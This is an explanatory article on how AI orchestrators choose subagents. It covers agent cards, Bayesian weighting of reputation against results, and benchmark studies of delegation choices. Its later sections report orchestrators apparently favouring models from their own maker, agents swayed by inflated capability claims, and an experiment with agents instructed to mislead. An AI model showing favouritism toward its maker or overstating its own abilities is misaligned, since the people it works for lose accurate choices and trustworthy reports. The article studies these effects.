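# Reputation and observed evidence when AI orchestrators delegate to subagents

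## What does an orchestrator know about the agents it chooses from?

An orchestrator is an AI agent that divides a job into parts, picks other AI agents, called subagents, to do them, and combines what they return. The harness is the software that passes messages between the models, grants permissions and determines what the orchestrator sees.

Suppose a user complains that an online shop applies the same discount code twice. The orchestrator gives the repair to a writer, a subagent that changes the code. A tester runs the shop's tests on the changed version, and a reviewer reads the change for mistakes that no test covers. The orchestrator then decides whether to accept the repair. Any of these subagents may be good or bad at its part, and the orchestrator often has to choose them before seeing any of them work.

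Orchestrators delegate partly because a model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, is limited. Anthropic's documentation for its coding tool Claude Code recommends a subagent when a side task would otherwise flood the main conversation with search results and logs. The subagent reads these in its own context window and returns a summary. Delegation can also save money, because a cheap, fast model can do the simple parts. It allows specialisation too, since narrow instructions and a short list of tools keep a reviewer from rewriting the code. Subagents can also work in parallel. OpenAI's *Subagents*, the guide to delegation in its coding agent Codex, has an example in which six subagents examine one proposed change at the same time, including one that looks for security problems and another that looks for unreliable tests.

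Delegation costs more money because every subagent does its own model and tool work. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal for how agents should hand work to one another, describes a level of complexity below which an agent should do the task itself. Below that level, the overhead of negotiating and checking can exceed the task's value.

### What coding tools display

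A Claude Code subagent is a text file whose only required fields are a name and a description. Claude delegates by comparing the task with these descriptions. Whoever sets up the subagent writes the description or asks Claude to write it. Anthropic advises keeping descriptions short because they take up room in the orchestrator's context, and Claude Code displays a warning once they total more than 15,000 tokens (word fragments). OpenAI's Codex requires a name, a description and instructions for each custom subagent. OpenCode, a similar open-source tool, makes the description optional but strongly recommends one, because it includes the description in the list of subagents that the orchestrator reads.

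An orchestrator sees a name and a short description for each subagent. The sample reviewer in OpenCode's *Agents*, for example, has the description "Reviews changes for correctness and regressions". An orchestrator can learn from this what the subagent is for, but not how often it finds bugs. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI lists a field for ratings or past results. Claude Code has an optional memory field, which gives a subagent a folder that persists between conversations. The folder holds the subagent's own notes on matters such as patterns in the code, but no count of how often its work was correct.

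The setup file can also name the model that the subagent runs on. In Claude Code, the orchestrator can pick the model when it starts a subagent, using a short family name such as opus or haiku, which in effect picks a price tier. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a study of how displayed identities affect delegation, describes harnesses that show the orchestrator which model each subagent runs on and how that model relates to the orchestrator's own.

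An agent may run on a different model from the one displayed, sometimes for a harmless reason. When an organisation's rules block the model that a Claude Code subagent should run on, the tool substitutes a permitted one and, in an interactive session, usually warns the user. A fault can have the same effect without a warning. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Issue where ChatGPT Codex sub-agents inherit the parent model*, a user describes configuring several subagents to run on the economical model Luna and then exhausting a usage quota almost at once. The loss of the quota led the user to suspect that the subagents had run on the parent's more expensive model, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is one person's account.

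Systems differ in how much of the choice they leave to the orchestrator. Claude delegates on its own judgement, although a user can force it to use a particular subagent by typing the subagent's name after an @ sign. As of June 2026, Codex started subagents only when the user explicitly asked. Newer OpenAI documentation describes a top setting, Ultra, at which ChatGPT may delegate suitable work without being asked.

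### Agent cards

Inside one coding tool, the same person or company usually controls the orchestrator and its subagents. When the orchestrator and the agent belong to different companies, nobody controls both, and the agent's owner advertises its abilities in a file called an agent card. The format is part of the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), an open standard that Google published in April 2025. The A2A Project's *Agent Discovery in A2A* compares the card to a business card. An orchestrator can fetch the card from a fixed address on the agent's web domain, look it up in a catalogue, or find it in its own configuration.

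*We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) describes what an agent's card contains. Version 1.0 has fourteen fields, of which eight are required: the agent's name, description, version and skills, where to reach it, which protocol features it supports, and what kinds of input and output it handles. Each skill has a name and a free-text description, and may include sample requests. The publisher's identity and a cryptographic signature are optional. The orchestrator fetches the candidates' cards and loads their free text into its context window, and the model uses that text to decide which agent to call, without a person reviewing the cards first.

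An agent's card has no field for its underlying model, error rate, customer ratings or past jobs. Some of these omissions are deliberate. *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers (Ghumare, 2026), explains that the protocol treats agents as opaque, so the orchestrator never sees an agent's model, tools, memory or plan. Ghumare calls the sample requests in a card "closer to product copy than to documentation". The standard also doesn't define what a skill's name means. According to the guide's second part, developers therefore still have to match tasks to agents with a model call or their own routing table.

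A signature lets an orchestrator confirm who published the card and that nobody has altered it since, but Guirao Aguilera and colleagues point out that a correctly signed card can still contain false claims. Deliberately manipulated cards are a separate problem. Google Cloud's *AgentCard*, a trimmed version of the format, omits the signature and the publisher and keeps only the name, description, interfaces, version and skills.

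Public cards are still rare. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues probed 36.1 million web domains and found 310 valid cards. Their probe would have missed cards on private company networks, so the count is weak evidence about use inside firms, but an open market in which orchestrators choose among strangers' agents hardly existed at the time.

### Reputation, evidence and trust

The signals that can reach an orchestrator differ most in who produces them and in how far the orchestrator can check them.

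| Signal | Who produces it | What the orchestrator can check | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model name, maker, price tier | The harness, or whoever configured it | Usually nothing; the operator may be able to look up which model ran | Reputation (label) |
| Role, credential or self-description | The subagent's owner; for a credential, its issuer | Who issued it, if there is a signature | Reputation (label) |
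| Rating | The agent itself, its maker, users or other agents | Little, unless the cases behind it come attached | Reputation (rating) |
| Summary of measured results | A third party, such as a testing group | The method, if published; sometimes a repeat of the test | Between the two |
| Record | The orchestrator's own observation, or a log of cases | Each past success or failure, if the outcome was clear | Observed evidence |
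| Current evidence | The present job: an answer's content, test results, another agent's objection | The work itself, at a cost in time and tokens | Observed evidence |

An agent's reputation is its labels and ratings, which are available before the orchestrator has seen it work. Observed evidence is the agent's record plus the current evidence. A self-description can include both kinds of reputation: "code reviewer" is a label, and "finds 95% of bugs" is a rating from the agent's owner.

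Third-party summaries are hard to classify as either reputation or observed evidence. Suppose a testing group reports that a model completed 410 of 500 repairs. The group observed the results, so its figure is better evidence than an unsupported claim. But the orchestrator sees only the total, so it cannot tell whether any of the repairs involved a problem like a double discount, or whether the tested version is the one now on offer.

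Current evidence is the only signal about the job at hand, and delegation leaves the orchestrator with less of it. A subagent that reads ten thousand lines of logs and returns a paragraph saves space in the orchestrator's context window but omits most of what the orchestrator could have checked. The orchestrator can still open the changed files or rerun the tests, but every check reduces the savings from delegation.

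How much an orchestrator needs reputation depends on the task. Tomašev and colleagues observe that a delegator needs almost no trust when work is easy to check, as with mathematical proofs or formally verified code. Open-ended research is hard to check, so the delegator needs either a highly trusted agent or resource-intensive oversight. They propose splitting a job repeatedly until each part has a suitable check. In the shop, this works well for the repair, because a test can apply the code twice and check the result. It works less well for judging whether the repair will be easy to maintain.

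Tomašev and colleagues use the word "reputation" more narrowly than the table does. They mean the "public, verifiable history of an agent's reliability", which is closer to a record. They discuss one design in which a ledger that nobody can alter holds an entry for every completed task, with the result, the resources used, whether the agent met its deadline and how good the delegator judged the work to be. In the table's terms, an orchestrator has a record if it reads the individual entries and a rating if it reads only a score computed from them. Even an accurate ledger can make an agent look more reliable than it is, because the agent can raise its score by accepting only easy jobs. Tomašev and colleagues therefore also consider signed credentials for particular skills, which other agents would issue. These are proposals, and the setup files and agent cards described above have no field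 for such a history.

On their account, trust is a private threshold that the delegator sets for each task, and an agent with an excellent public history may fall short of it when the stakes are high. They also define trust as the delegator's degree of belief in the agent, but that is the estimate that has to meet the threshold. If an orchestrator expects a reviewer to be right nine times in ten, that might be enough for a change to the shop's colours but not for a change to the way the shop charges cards.

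### Four decisions that depend on trust

Choosing who gets the work is the most visible of the decisions that depend on trust. Mao and colleagues distinguish four, which they call scope, verification, adoption and execution. Scope is who receives the work, here the repair. Verification is who checks it. Adoption is whose advice the orchestrator takes, say when the reviewer objects to the repair and the writer defends it. Execution is who may act, such as by changing the code that runs the live shop. An agent can deserve trust for one of these and not for another. A cheap model may be adequate for finding the discount code in the shop's files but a poor choice for installing the new version.

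In practice, people often decide which agents may act before the orchestrator chooses one. The sample reviewers from OpenCode and OpenAI can read files but not edit them, whichever model runs them. Permission can also come from the session. When a Claude Code user has switched the main conversation to a mode that accepts edits automatically, subagents run in that mode too, even if their own files set a stricter one, though limits on which tools they can use still apply. Codex likewise applies the user's current permission choices to subagents, even where their files set different defaults. Neither kind of permission depends on what is known about the subagent's reliability. Tomašev and colleagues want permission to depend on reliability instead: agents with little trust would work under spending caps and mandatory oversight, and a sudden drop in an agent's reputation score would cancel its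 access.

### Estimates that change with results

Any such decision depends on an estimate of how reliable each agent is. An orchestrator built on a language model does not have to hold that estimate as an explicit number, and the estimate may show only in the model's choices. In statistics, the estimate before observed results are included is called the prior, and the updated estimate that also includes them is called the posterior. For an unfamiliar agent, the prior can come only from reputation. If the writer has a famous name but botches four out of five repairs, the posterior should be lower than the prior. How much lower depends on the prior strength, which is the number of observed jobs the reputation is equivalent to.

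An orchestrator sees results only from agents that it uses or checks, a limitation known as selective feedback. If it always sends repairs to the same familiar subagent, it may never find out that an unknown one on the list would have done better. It can reduce this problem through exploration, which means giving work to a less-known agent to learn how good it is.

Regret measures how far such choices fall short, in total, of always choosing the best available agent. If the best writer would have completed 90 of 100 repairs and the orchestrator's choices completed 80, the regret is ten repairs. Exploration usually adds to regret at first, since some of the unknown agents turn out to be bad, and it reduces total regret only if enough work remains for the orchestrator to use what it has learned. An orchestrator with a single bug to fix gains nothing by exploring, while one with a thousand repairs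 still to hand out loses little by giving an unknown agent a few trial jobs.

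## How much should a reputation count against fresh results?

Suppose the shop's orchestrator has to choose between two writers for its next repair. Agent A has a rating of 0.9, so by reputation it completes nine repairs in ten. But the orchestrator has watched A attempt ten repairs, and only three worked. Agent B has no rating, and eight of its ten repairs worked. A may still be the better choice despite its worse results, depending on the prior strength, which is the number of observed jobs that A's rating is worth.

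### The update, step by step

Let p be an agent's reliability, meaning its unknown chance of getting a job of this kind right. Assume for now that p stays fixed and that jobs succeed or fail independently of one another. The orchestrator can't know p in advance, so its belief is a spread of probability over all the values from 0 to 1. Statisticians often give that spread the shape of a Beta distribution, whose height at each p is proportional to

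p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1)

The mean of this distribution is a/(a + b). *A normative inference approach for optimal sample sizes in decisions from experience* interprets a and b as numbers of "virtual prior observations", a of them successes and b failures. A rating r with prior strength n becomes a Beta distribution with a = rn and b = (1 − r)n, which has mean r and n virtual observations in total. *Bayesian Power‐Based Sample Size Determination for Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* uses this conversion to plan medical trials. If A's rating has a prior strength of 20, it counts as 18 virtual successes and 2 virtual failures.

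Now the agent does m real jobs and succeeds in s of them. For any given p, the chance of that result is proportional to p^s × (1 − p)^(m − s). Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior by this chance, which just adds the exponents:

p^(rn + s − 1) × (1 − p)^((1 − r)n + m − s − 1)

This is another Beta distribution, with the real successes and failures added to the imaginary ones. Its mean is the posterior estimate:

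(rn + s) / (n + m)

The result is an average of the rating and the observed success rate, weighted n to m.

B has no rating, so we use a uniform prior, which treats every value of p as equally likely. This is equivalent to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, so B's estimate is (1 + 8)/(2 + 10) = 0.75. With n = 20, A's estimate is (18 + 3)/(20 + 10) = 0.70, and B is the better choice. With n = 100, A's estimate is (90 + 3)/(100 + 10), or about 0.85, and A is better. The choice flips at n = 30, where both estimates are 0.75. It is wrong as a general rule to trust only the evidence, which amounts to setting n at zero, or only the reputation, which amounts to making n unlimited.

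B's lead at n = 20 is also uncertain. Both estimates rest on few jobs, and the probability that B is the more reliable agent is 65%.

Reputation counts help mainly when agents differ a lot in reliability. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed estimating online traders' reliability from counts of good and bad outcomes. With a uniform prior, seven good outcomes and one bad give an estimate of 0.8. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents*, had language-model agents keep such counts about one another, with a model judging whether each message was sound. In groups of five tested on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that spans many subjects, the counts raised accuracy only from 86.9% to 88.2% when all five agents were honest, but from 33.3% to 83.0% when three had instructions to mislead.

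### What a rating is worth

A rating doesn't come with its prior strength attached, but the Beta distribution offers a way to find one. Its variance is r(1 − r)/(n + 1), and the square root of that is the typical distance between the rating and the agent's true reliability. So choosing n comes down to asking how far off such ratings tend to be. For a rating of 0.9:

| Typical error of the rating | Prior strength n | A's estimate after 3 of 10 | Better choice |
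|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 8 | 0.57 | B |
| 0.07 | 20 | 0.70 | B |
| 0.05 | 30 | 0.75 | Neither |
| 0.03 | 100 | 0.85 | A |

Anyone who prefers A implicitly assumes that ratings like A's are accurate to within about five percentage points. An operator with logs on many agents could check this by comparing the agents' ratings with their later success rates, allowing for chance variation in those rates.

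### The case for leaning on reputation

Statisticians have made this kind of comparison most thoroughly in baseball, because a season supplies both an early record and a later result to test predictions against. In *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, Efron and Morris (1975) used the first 45 turns at bat of 18 major-league players in the 1970 season to predict their averages for the rest of it. They moved each player's early average 79% of the way towards the group's average, a technique called shrinkage. Compared with predicting that each player would keep his early average, this reduced total squared error from 17.56 to 5.01 and improved the prediction for 15 of the 18 players. In the formula above, the group average counted for roughly 170 turns at bat, nearly four times as much as the player's own record.

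*In-Season Prediction of Batting Averages* (Brown, 2008) repeated the exercise on the 2005 season, with 499 players in the final comparison. Players' own averages from the first three months predicted the rest of the season less accurately than the overall mean did. The best shrinkage method cut the overall mean's error by about 40%, so the early records did contain information, but much of that information was whether a player was a pitcher. Pitchers averaged 0.153 in the first half and everyone else 0.255, and once Brown predicted each group by its own mean, individual records added almost nothing. With only one month of results, the group mean was the best predictor available.

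An orchestrator that has seen two or three jobs from each agent is in a similar position, and a label may well be its best guide. How well the comparison holds depends on how much the agents differ. Major-league batters are close to one another in ability, so 45 turns at bat mostly measure luck. But if the available writers average 0.7 in reliability, with a typical spread of 0.2, the variance formula makes the group average count only as much as about four observed jobs, and ten observed repairs should easily outweigh it.

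Shrinkage can also give a poor estimate for an individual even when it improves estimates across the group. Roberto Clemente was batting 0.400 after 45 turns at bat, the method pulled his estimate down to 0.290, and he hit 0.346 for the rest of the season. Efron and Morris note that his performance in other years had already shown him to be exceptional. An agent's own reputation deserves more weight than the average for its kind, if real results support it.

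Reputation should count for more when outcomes are noisy. Suppose the shop's reviewer passes 90% of good repairs but also 30% of bad ones. A writer who gets only 30% of repairs right will have 48% pass. The orchestrator can correct for this by subtracting 0.3 from the pass rate and dividing by 0.6, but the division also magnifies the random error in the pass rate. For a writer with a reliability of 0.75, ten such verdicts carry as much information as three or four outcomes checked without error, so a reputation worth four jobs would count about as much as the ten verdicts.

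If the reviewer passes good and bad work equally often, its verdicts carry no information, and the orchestrator should keep its reputation-based estimate. This can easily happen when an orchestrator judges work by reading it. Mittal (2026), in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, describes a planning agent that hires another agent to summarise the indemnification clauses of a contract. The summary is fluent and well organised, but it is unreliable about which party indemnifies which, and nothing in the exchange reveals the fault. If the planner logs the job as a success, it raises its estimate because the summary reads well. A rating from someone who could check such summaries would be better evidence than any number of jobs that only looked fine.

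### When past jobs should count for less

All this assumes that the reputation describes the agent and the work at hand. Medical statisticians face the same problem when they use an old trial to analyse a new one, and they often use a power prior. In *Power Prior Distributions for Regression Models*, Ibrahim and Chen (2000) raise the likelihood of the old data, meaning the probability of those data for each possible value of the unknown quantity, to a power between 0 and 1. The old data are ignored at 0 and count in full at 1. For example, a record of 90 successes in 100 jobs has the likelihood p^90 × (1 − p)^10, where p is the chance of success. Raising this to the power one fifth gives p^18 × (1 − p)^2, so the record counts as 18 successes in 20 jobs.

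If A's rating summarises 100 past jobs and they deserve full weight, A's estimate after the three successes in ten is 0.85 and A wins. If they deserve one fifth, they are worth 20 jobs, the estimate is 0.70, and the choice flips back to B. Any weight below 0.3 favours B. (Giving A the same uniform starting point as B, as *Handling Poor Accrual in Pediatric Trials* does for its discounted histories, only changes 0.70 to 0.69.)

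*The Influence of Baseline Marijuana Use on Treatment of Cocaine Dependence* gives two reasons for such a discount, which are that a large old data set can swamp a small new one and that the two samples may differ. The first reason is weak on its own, because if A's 100 past jobs were the same kind of work by the same agent, they should swamp ten new ones, and discounting them would waste good information. The possible differences between samples are the stronger reason, and for AI agents there are several.

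A rating earned on writing code may mean little for judging contracts. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) applies the strictest rule, under which an agent trusted in coding starts from a neutral score of 0.5 the first time it acts in medicine. This gives the agent's earlier record no weight, which seems too harsh when the skills are closely related. In *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, Xia and Wang (2026) argue that a record with one payment app is reasonable prior evidence about a closely related one, and they let related skills share evidence at a reduced weight.

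The plain Beta model assumes that an agent's behaviour never changes, as ElSalamouny (2009) points out. Jøsang and Ismail relax this assumption with a forgetting factor, which gives older results less weight. With a factor of 0.9, the latest job counts fully, the one before it counts 0.9, and the one before that 0.81. However long the record, its combined weight never exceeds that of ten jobs. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) applies a version of this to negotiating language models, which only count good and bad events while ordinary code does the arithmetic. Trust there stays between 1/12 and 11/12, the values that ten straight failures or successes would produce in the plain model from a uniform start.

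*Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* handles age differently, by moving the score itself halfway to 0.5 every 30 days. A score of 0.9 drops to 0.7 after a month without new results and to 0.6 after two. This treats an uncertain estimate as a mediocre one. If most agents on the market are good, an agent with no recent results is probably good too, so it is better to keep the 0.9 but require fewer new results to overturn it.

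An agent's maker can replace its model without changing the agent's name or description, which Mittal calls drift. Mittal proposes that a version change should cancel the earlier evidence and force a fresh evaluation, and that claims should expire even without a version change, for example after thirty days. Cancelling all the earlier evidence is safe but wasteful if the maker's past updates have rarely made the agent worse. If nobody announces the swap, only the expiry date helps, by limiting how long the old rating stays valid.

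Jøsang and Ismail add up feedback from different sources only if the sources are independent, so that nothing counts twice. Suppose five directories all list A at 0.9, each citing 100 jobs, but all five took the figure from the same test. Adding them up would give 500 jobs instead of the correct 100, and A's three successes in ten fresh jobs would lower its estimate only from 0.9 to 0.89. Fresh results can overlap in the same way. If A's ten jobs were all repairs of versions of one bug in the discount code, its seven failures amount to roughly one failure.

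Makers profit from generous descriptions of their own agents. In Mittal's analysis, when callers cannot tell honest claims from inflated ones, a careful maker gains nothing from being reliable and has little reason to remain so. A maker's own rating of 0.9 without evidence therefore deserves a prior strength near zero. It can deserve more if the maker names the test, the date and the number of cases, and if someone else can rerun the test.

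For third-party raters, Jøsang and Ismail give a formula that discounts a report according to the rater's own record. If a rater whose advice has proved good eight times and never bad reports that A succeeded in 90 of 100 jobs, the report counts as about seven jobs. Even a report of a million jobs from this rater could not count for more than eight. This discount is severe, but raters can gain from faking honesty. Jøsang and Ismail describe an attempt to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805, in which two of the fraudsters had built up good ratings partly by rating each other.

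None of these considerations gives an exact weight. *The relationship between the power prior and hierarchical models* (Chen and Ibrahim, 2006) formally derives a guide value. The weight can also be treated as unknown and estimated from the data, but this approach is not fully neutral. *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior* (Shen, 2023) proves for a broad class of models that the estimated weight converges to zero if the old and new data differ at all, but does not converge to one when they agree completely.

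When data are limited, the weight learned for older evidence depends heavily on the starting assumptions. Ibrahim and Chen used an AIDS trial with 823 patients to inform a second one with 183. Depending on what they assumed beforehand, the average learned weight of the older trial ranged from 2% to 53%. At 2% the combined data were compatible with no benefit from the drug, but at 53% they pointed to a benefit. Ibrahim and Chen advise running the analysis with several weights. An orchestrator could do the same. If its choice of subagent changes between weights that all seem reasonable, it doesn't have enough evidence to settle the choice.

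A very surprising result should lower the weight given to a reputation. If A's rating is sound and worth 100 jobs, A would succeed at exactly three of ten jobs about once in 30,000 sets of ten. If the orchestrator initially assigns a 1% chance that the rating belongs to some other model and is no evidence about A, three successes in ten raise that chance to 96%, and A's estimate drops to 0.35. With seven successes in ten, the estimate would be 0.88, and the 1% chance would have made almost no difference. The 0.85 in the last row of the table is therefore correct only if the orchestrator is practically certain that the rating applies, and few orchestrators should be that certain where the model behind a name can change.

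### From an estimate to a decision

The most reliable agent may still need checking. Suppose a check costs $1 and always catches a bad repair. The check is worth buying when the chance of an error times the cost of missing it exceeds $1. For an agent with an estimated reliability of 0.85, a missed error would have to cost more than about $7, and for an agent at 0.99, more than $100. An error in how the shop charges cards could easily cost more than $100.

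Errors also accumulate when agents delegate further. In Mittal's example, a chain of three agents that are each right 85% of the time produces a correct final answer only about 61% of the time. Tomašev and colleagues want stricter limits on irreversible actions. Sending an email can't be undone, so an agent might be free to draft one but need approval to send it, even if its estimated reliability is the same for both.

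For high-stakes decisions, *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* replaces an agent's success rate with the lower end of a 95% confidence range. Eight successes in ten count as 0.49, while 80 in 100 count as 0.71. For a single job, this is more cautious than necessary to minimize expected errors, which depend only on the mean of the estimate. It makes more sense when one estimate will govern a thousand jobs, because a mistake in it would affect all of them. The drawback is that new agents score badly simply because they have short records.

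That loss can be large when enough work remains for exploration to be worthwhile. Suppose a third writer, C, has no rating and no record, so its estimated reliability is 0.5, and assume for simplicity that the orchestrator knows B's reliability is exactly 0.75. If the orchestrator has 1,000 repairs to assign and gives C the first ten as a trial, it loses 2.5 successful repairs on average compared with giving them to B. It would switch to C only after nine or ten successes, which has a probability of 2/11 under a uniform prior. Averaged over all outcomes, the option to switch adds about 22 successful repairs over the remaining 990. The trial produces a net gain on average when more than 110 jobs remain after it.

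C's reputation could change that calculation. If C had a rating of 0.5 with a prior strength of 20, even ten successes in ten jobs would raise its estimated success rate only to 0.67. No result could make the orchestrator switch, so a ten-job trial would be a waste.

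## Whom do orchestrators pick when they know little more than a name?

When an orchestrator knows only the name of a subagent's model, its prior comes from what it learned about that name in training. This prior can be informative because models that do well on one kind of task tend to do well on others. The research group Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between them. If scores roughly follow a normal distribution, the model that scores higher on one benchmark also scores higher on another about three times in four. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) analyzes frontier models' scores and finds that a single component accounts for 79.4% of the variance.

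These figures probably overstate how useful a name is in practice. Epoch AI notes that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations, but an orchestrator usually chooses among models of about the same age. Models can also have uneven strengths. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a smaller second component, named after Anthropic's Claude, associated with being good at agentic tasks but weak at vision and mathematics. In *DEPART* (2026), a study of models across many languages, a model's score on a particular reasoning benchmark typically differed by about 12 points from the score its overall strength would predict. The models' overall averages differed from one another by only about half as much. A name is therefore a fair guide to whether a model is strong, but a much poorer guide to which of several strong models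 should repair the shop's discount code.

### Eleven models choosing among one another

*DecisionBench* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well orchestrators make this choice. Each of eleven models from seven makers acted as orchestrator, with the other ten available as subagents. The orchestrator could do all the work itself or send parts of it to a subagent, which saw only the instructions the orchestrator wrote for it. The tasks came from three existing benchmarks: 133 GAIA questions that call for searching, reading and calculating; 132 τ-bench customer-service conversations governed by an airline's or a shop's policy; and 160 BFCL tasks that require correct calls to software functions over several turns. Every orchestrator attempted every task under five conditions, for a total of 23,375 runs.

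Before the main test, Gao and colleagues used a separate set of tasks to measure all eleven models' pass rates on seven skills, such as numerical calculation and finding information. During the main test, a rule-based program inferred from the orchestrator's preceding steps which skill each delegation mainly needed. A choice counted as correct if the orchestrator picked the subagent with the highest measured pass rate on that skill. Choosing at random among ten subagents would be correct about 10% of the time.

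| What the orchestrator had to go on | Delegations scored | Sent to the best-measured subagent |
|---|---|---|
| Names only | 339 | 14.2% |
| Maker claims and public leaderboards, placed in its instructions | 227 | 7.5% |
| Summaries by two AI judges, placed in its instructions | 233 | 15.5% |
| Measured pass rates, placed in its instructions | 250 | 20.8% |
| The same pass rates, fetched on demand | 122 | 29.5% |

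With names only, orchestrators chose slightly better than chance. Adding makers' claims and leaderboard results made their choices no better than random. The reason may be that this information sounds relevant but doesn't measure how a model performs on the work at hand. For example, the function-calling information in Claude Opus 4.7's profile consisted of Anthropic's report of a leading score on a benchmark other than BFCL, and an older model's BFCL result, from Opus 4.1, because Opus 4.7's was missing. The profile also included a recommendation to use Claude Sonnet 4.6 for simple, one-off calls.

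Orchestrators may also give such claims far more weight than they deserve. In *Advertising to Agents* (2026), two small OpenAI models chose between pairs of tools based on their listings. Praise in a listing raised that tool's share of choices by about 43 percentage points, at least as much as a verifiable specification did.

Orchestrators did better with measured pass rates partly because the same pass rates define the correct answer. An orchestrator that read all the profiles and always picked the subagent with the highest pass rate would have scored 100%. Even though they could look up the pass rates, orchestrators picked the top subagent less than a third of the time. Some of these misses may have been reasonable, because the instructions told orchestrators to consider cost, and a cheap subagent with nearly the highest pass rate still counted as a wrong choice.

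The top subagent was not always the best one, either. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked second at complying with a company's policy, passing 9 of 11 tasks. That result is compatible with a true pass rate of about 52% to 95%, so repeating the trial could easily have changed the ranking.

The measure also depends heavily on one skill. Of the 832 delegations scored in the four conditions with profiles, 688 fell into a default category for function calls that involved neither searching nor calculating, so the percentages mostly reflect how often orchestrators picked the model ranked first in that category. They are weak evidence about whether orchestrators can match different agents to different jobs.

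Gao and colleagues recommend letting orchestrators fetch profiles instead of putting them in the instructions. They suggest that a list in the instructions encourages an orchestrator to pick familiar names without reading the details. The comparison behind this advice, 29.5% against 20.8%, is suggestive but not firm, because chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in fifteen even if every delegation were independent.

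### Why better choices did not improve the work

The quality of the finished work hardly changed when orchestrators had more information than names. They averaged 40.7% on GAIA, 69.5% on τ-bench and 53.6% on BFCL when they saw only names, and 40.8%, 69.4% and 53.9% when they could request pass rates. None of the four conditions with profiles differed reliably from the names-only condition.

The main reason is probably that orchestrators rarely delegated. When they saw only names, they made 0.41 delegations per task on GAIA, 0.17 on BFCL and 0.02 on τ-bench, so even perfect choices could have affected only a minority of tasks. They delegated even less when they could fetch profiles. The number of scored delegations fell from 48 to 36, although the share that went to the top subagent doubled.

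The averages also hide large differences between orchestrators. When orchestrators could request pass rates, Gemini 3 Flash improved on GAIA from 40.6% to 57.1%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 31.6% to about 27%. Gao and colleagues ran each combination only once, so some of these changes may be due to chance.

They also estimated that average scores would have been 15 to 31 points higher, depending on the benchmark, if every task had gone to the subagent with the best pass rate on the main skill. This assumes that the orchestrator identifies the skill correctly and hands over the whole task. It also assumes that the subagent does as well as in the earlier trial despite seeing only the orchestrator's instructions, and that coordination doesn't lower scores. If subagents achieved only 70% of their measured pass rates, the gain would be 6 to 19 points.

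Even the lower range may be too high, because the highest of several noisy pass rates is usually high partly by luck. But the estimate allows only one subagent per task, and an orchestrator that split a task among several specialists might do better.

An orchestrator can get much of this potential gain without fine judgement about skills. On GAIA, MiniMax-M2.5 scored 17% as an orchestrator and would score an estimated 80% with perfect delegation. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 93% on the same questions, at about 6 cents per question compared with an average of 21 cents. MiniMax-M2.5 could have made most of the gain by passing whole questions to Gemini 3.1 Pro. When one available model is far ahead of the rest, as here, an orchestrator can delegate well with only that model's name.

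### Do models prefer their own maker?

Gao and colleagues also tested whether orchestrators favor models from their own maker. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek each had two models in the pool, so an orchestrator from one of these makers would send 10% of its delegations to its sibling, the maker's other model, by chance. GPT-5.5 chose its sibling in 19 of its 52 delegations, 3.65 times as often as chance. The ratio was 1.53 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 1.48 for Gemini 3 Flash, each with 594 delegations. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had a ratio of 1.85, but it delegated only 27 times and chose its sibling in five of them, where chance would produce about three. Anthropic's models showed no preference, and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose its sibling less often than chance, at a ratio of 0.70.

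These ratios can't separate family preference from good judgement. Gemini 3 Flash sent only 15% of its delegations to its sibling, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which looks like too few given that Pro scored 93% on GAIA. Gemini 3.1 Pro's sibling was the weaker Flash, so delegating to other models made sense. GPT-5.5 is the most convincing case of family preference, since its sibling GPT-5.4 was in a lower capability tier, though GPT-5.4 was also cheaper.

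An earlier experiment has the same ambiguity. In *ToolOrchestra*, Su, Diao and colleagues (2025) tested two orchestrators, GPT-5 and the small model Qwen3-8B, on 300 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions from many fields. They told the orchestrators to get the best results at the lowest cost. Each could call GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and two models from Alibaba's Qwen line, and saw a description of each model as well as its name. Qwen3-8B sent the work to GPT-5 in 73% of cases, and GPT-5 chose itself or GPT-5-mini in 98%.

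Qwen3-8B was probably right to rely on GPT-5, although Su and colleagues treat both patterns as biases. In their main tests, Qwen3-8B scored 4.7% on Humanity's Last Exam with only search and code tools, and 30.6% once it could also call other models. It also chose GPT-5 over models from its own family, the opposite of family preference.

GPT-5's choices are harder to defend. Its score fell from 35.1% with search and code tools to 21.2% when it could also delegate to other models, and Su and colleagues attribute the drop to its habit of calling GPT-5-mini. GPT-5 may have favored that model because OpenAI makes both, or because it was instructed to keep costs low. Its average cost did fall, from 30 to 18 cents per question across two of the benchmarks.

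Family preference is much clearer when people ask models for a recommendation. In *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Parikh (2026) asked 102 models to recommend brands in 42 categories. Anthropic's models named Claude in 92% of their answers about AI assistants, while other makers' models named it in 15%. But models didn't favour their makers' other products, and Google's models recommended Google search and Chrome less often than other models did. Recommending a model also differs from delegating work to it. The Anthropic models in DecisionBench showed no preference for their own family when they delegated actual work, though they are older than the newest ones Parikh tested.

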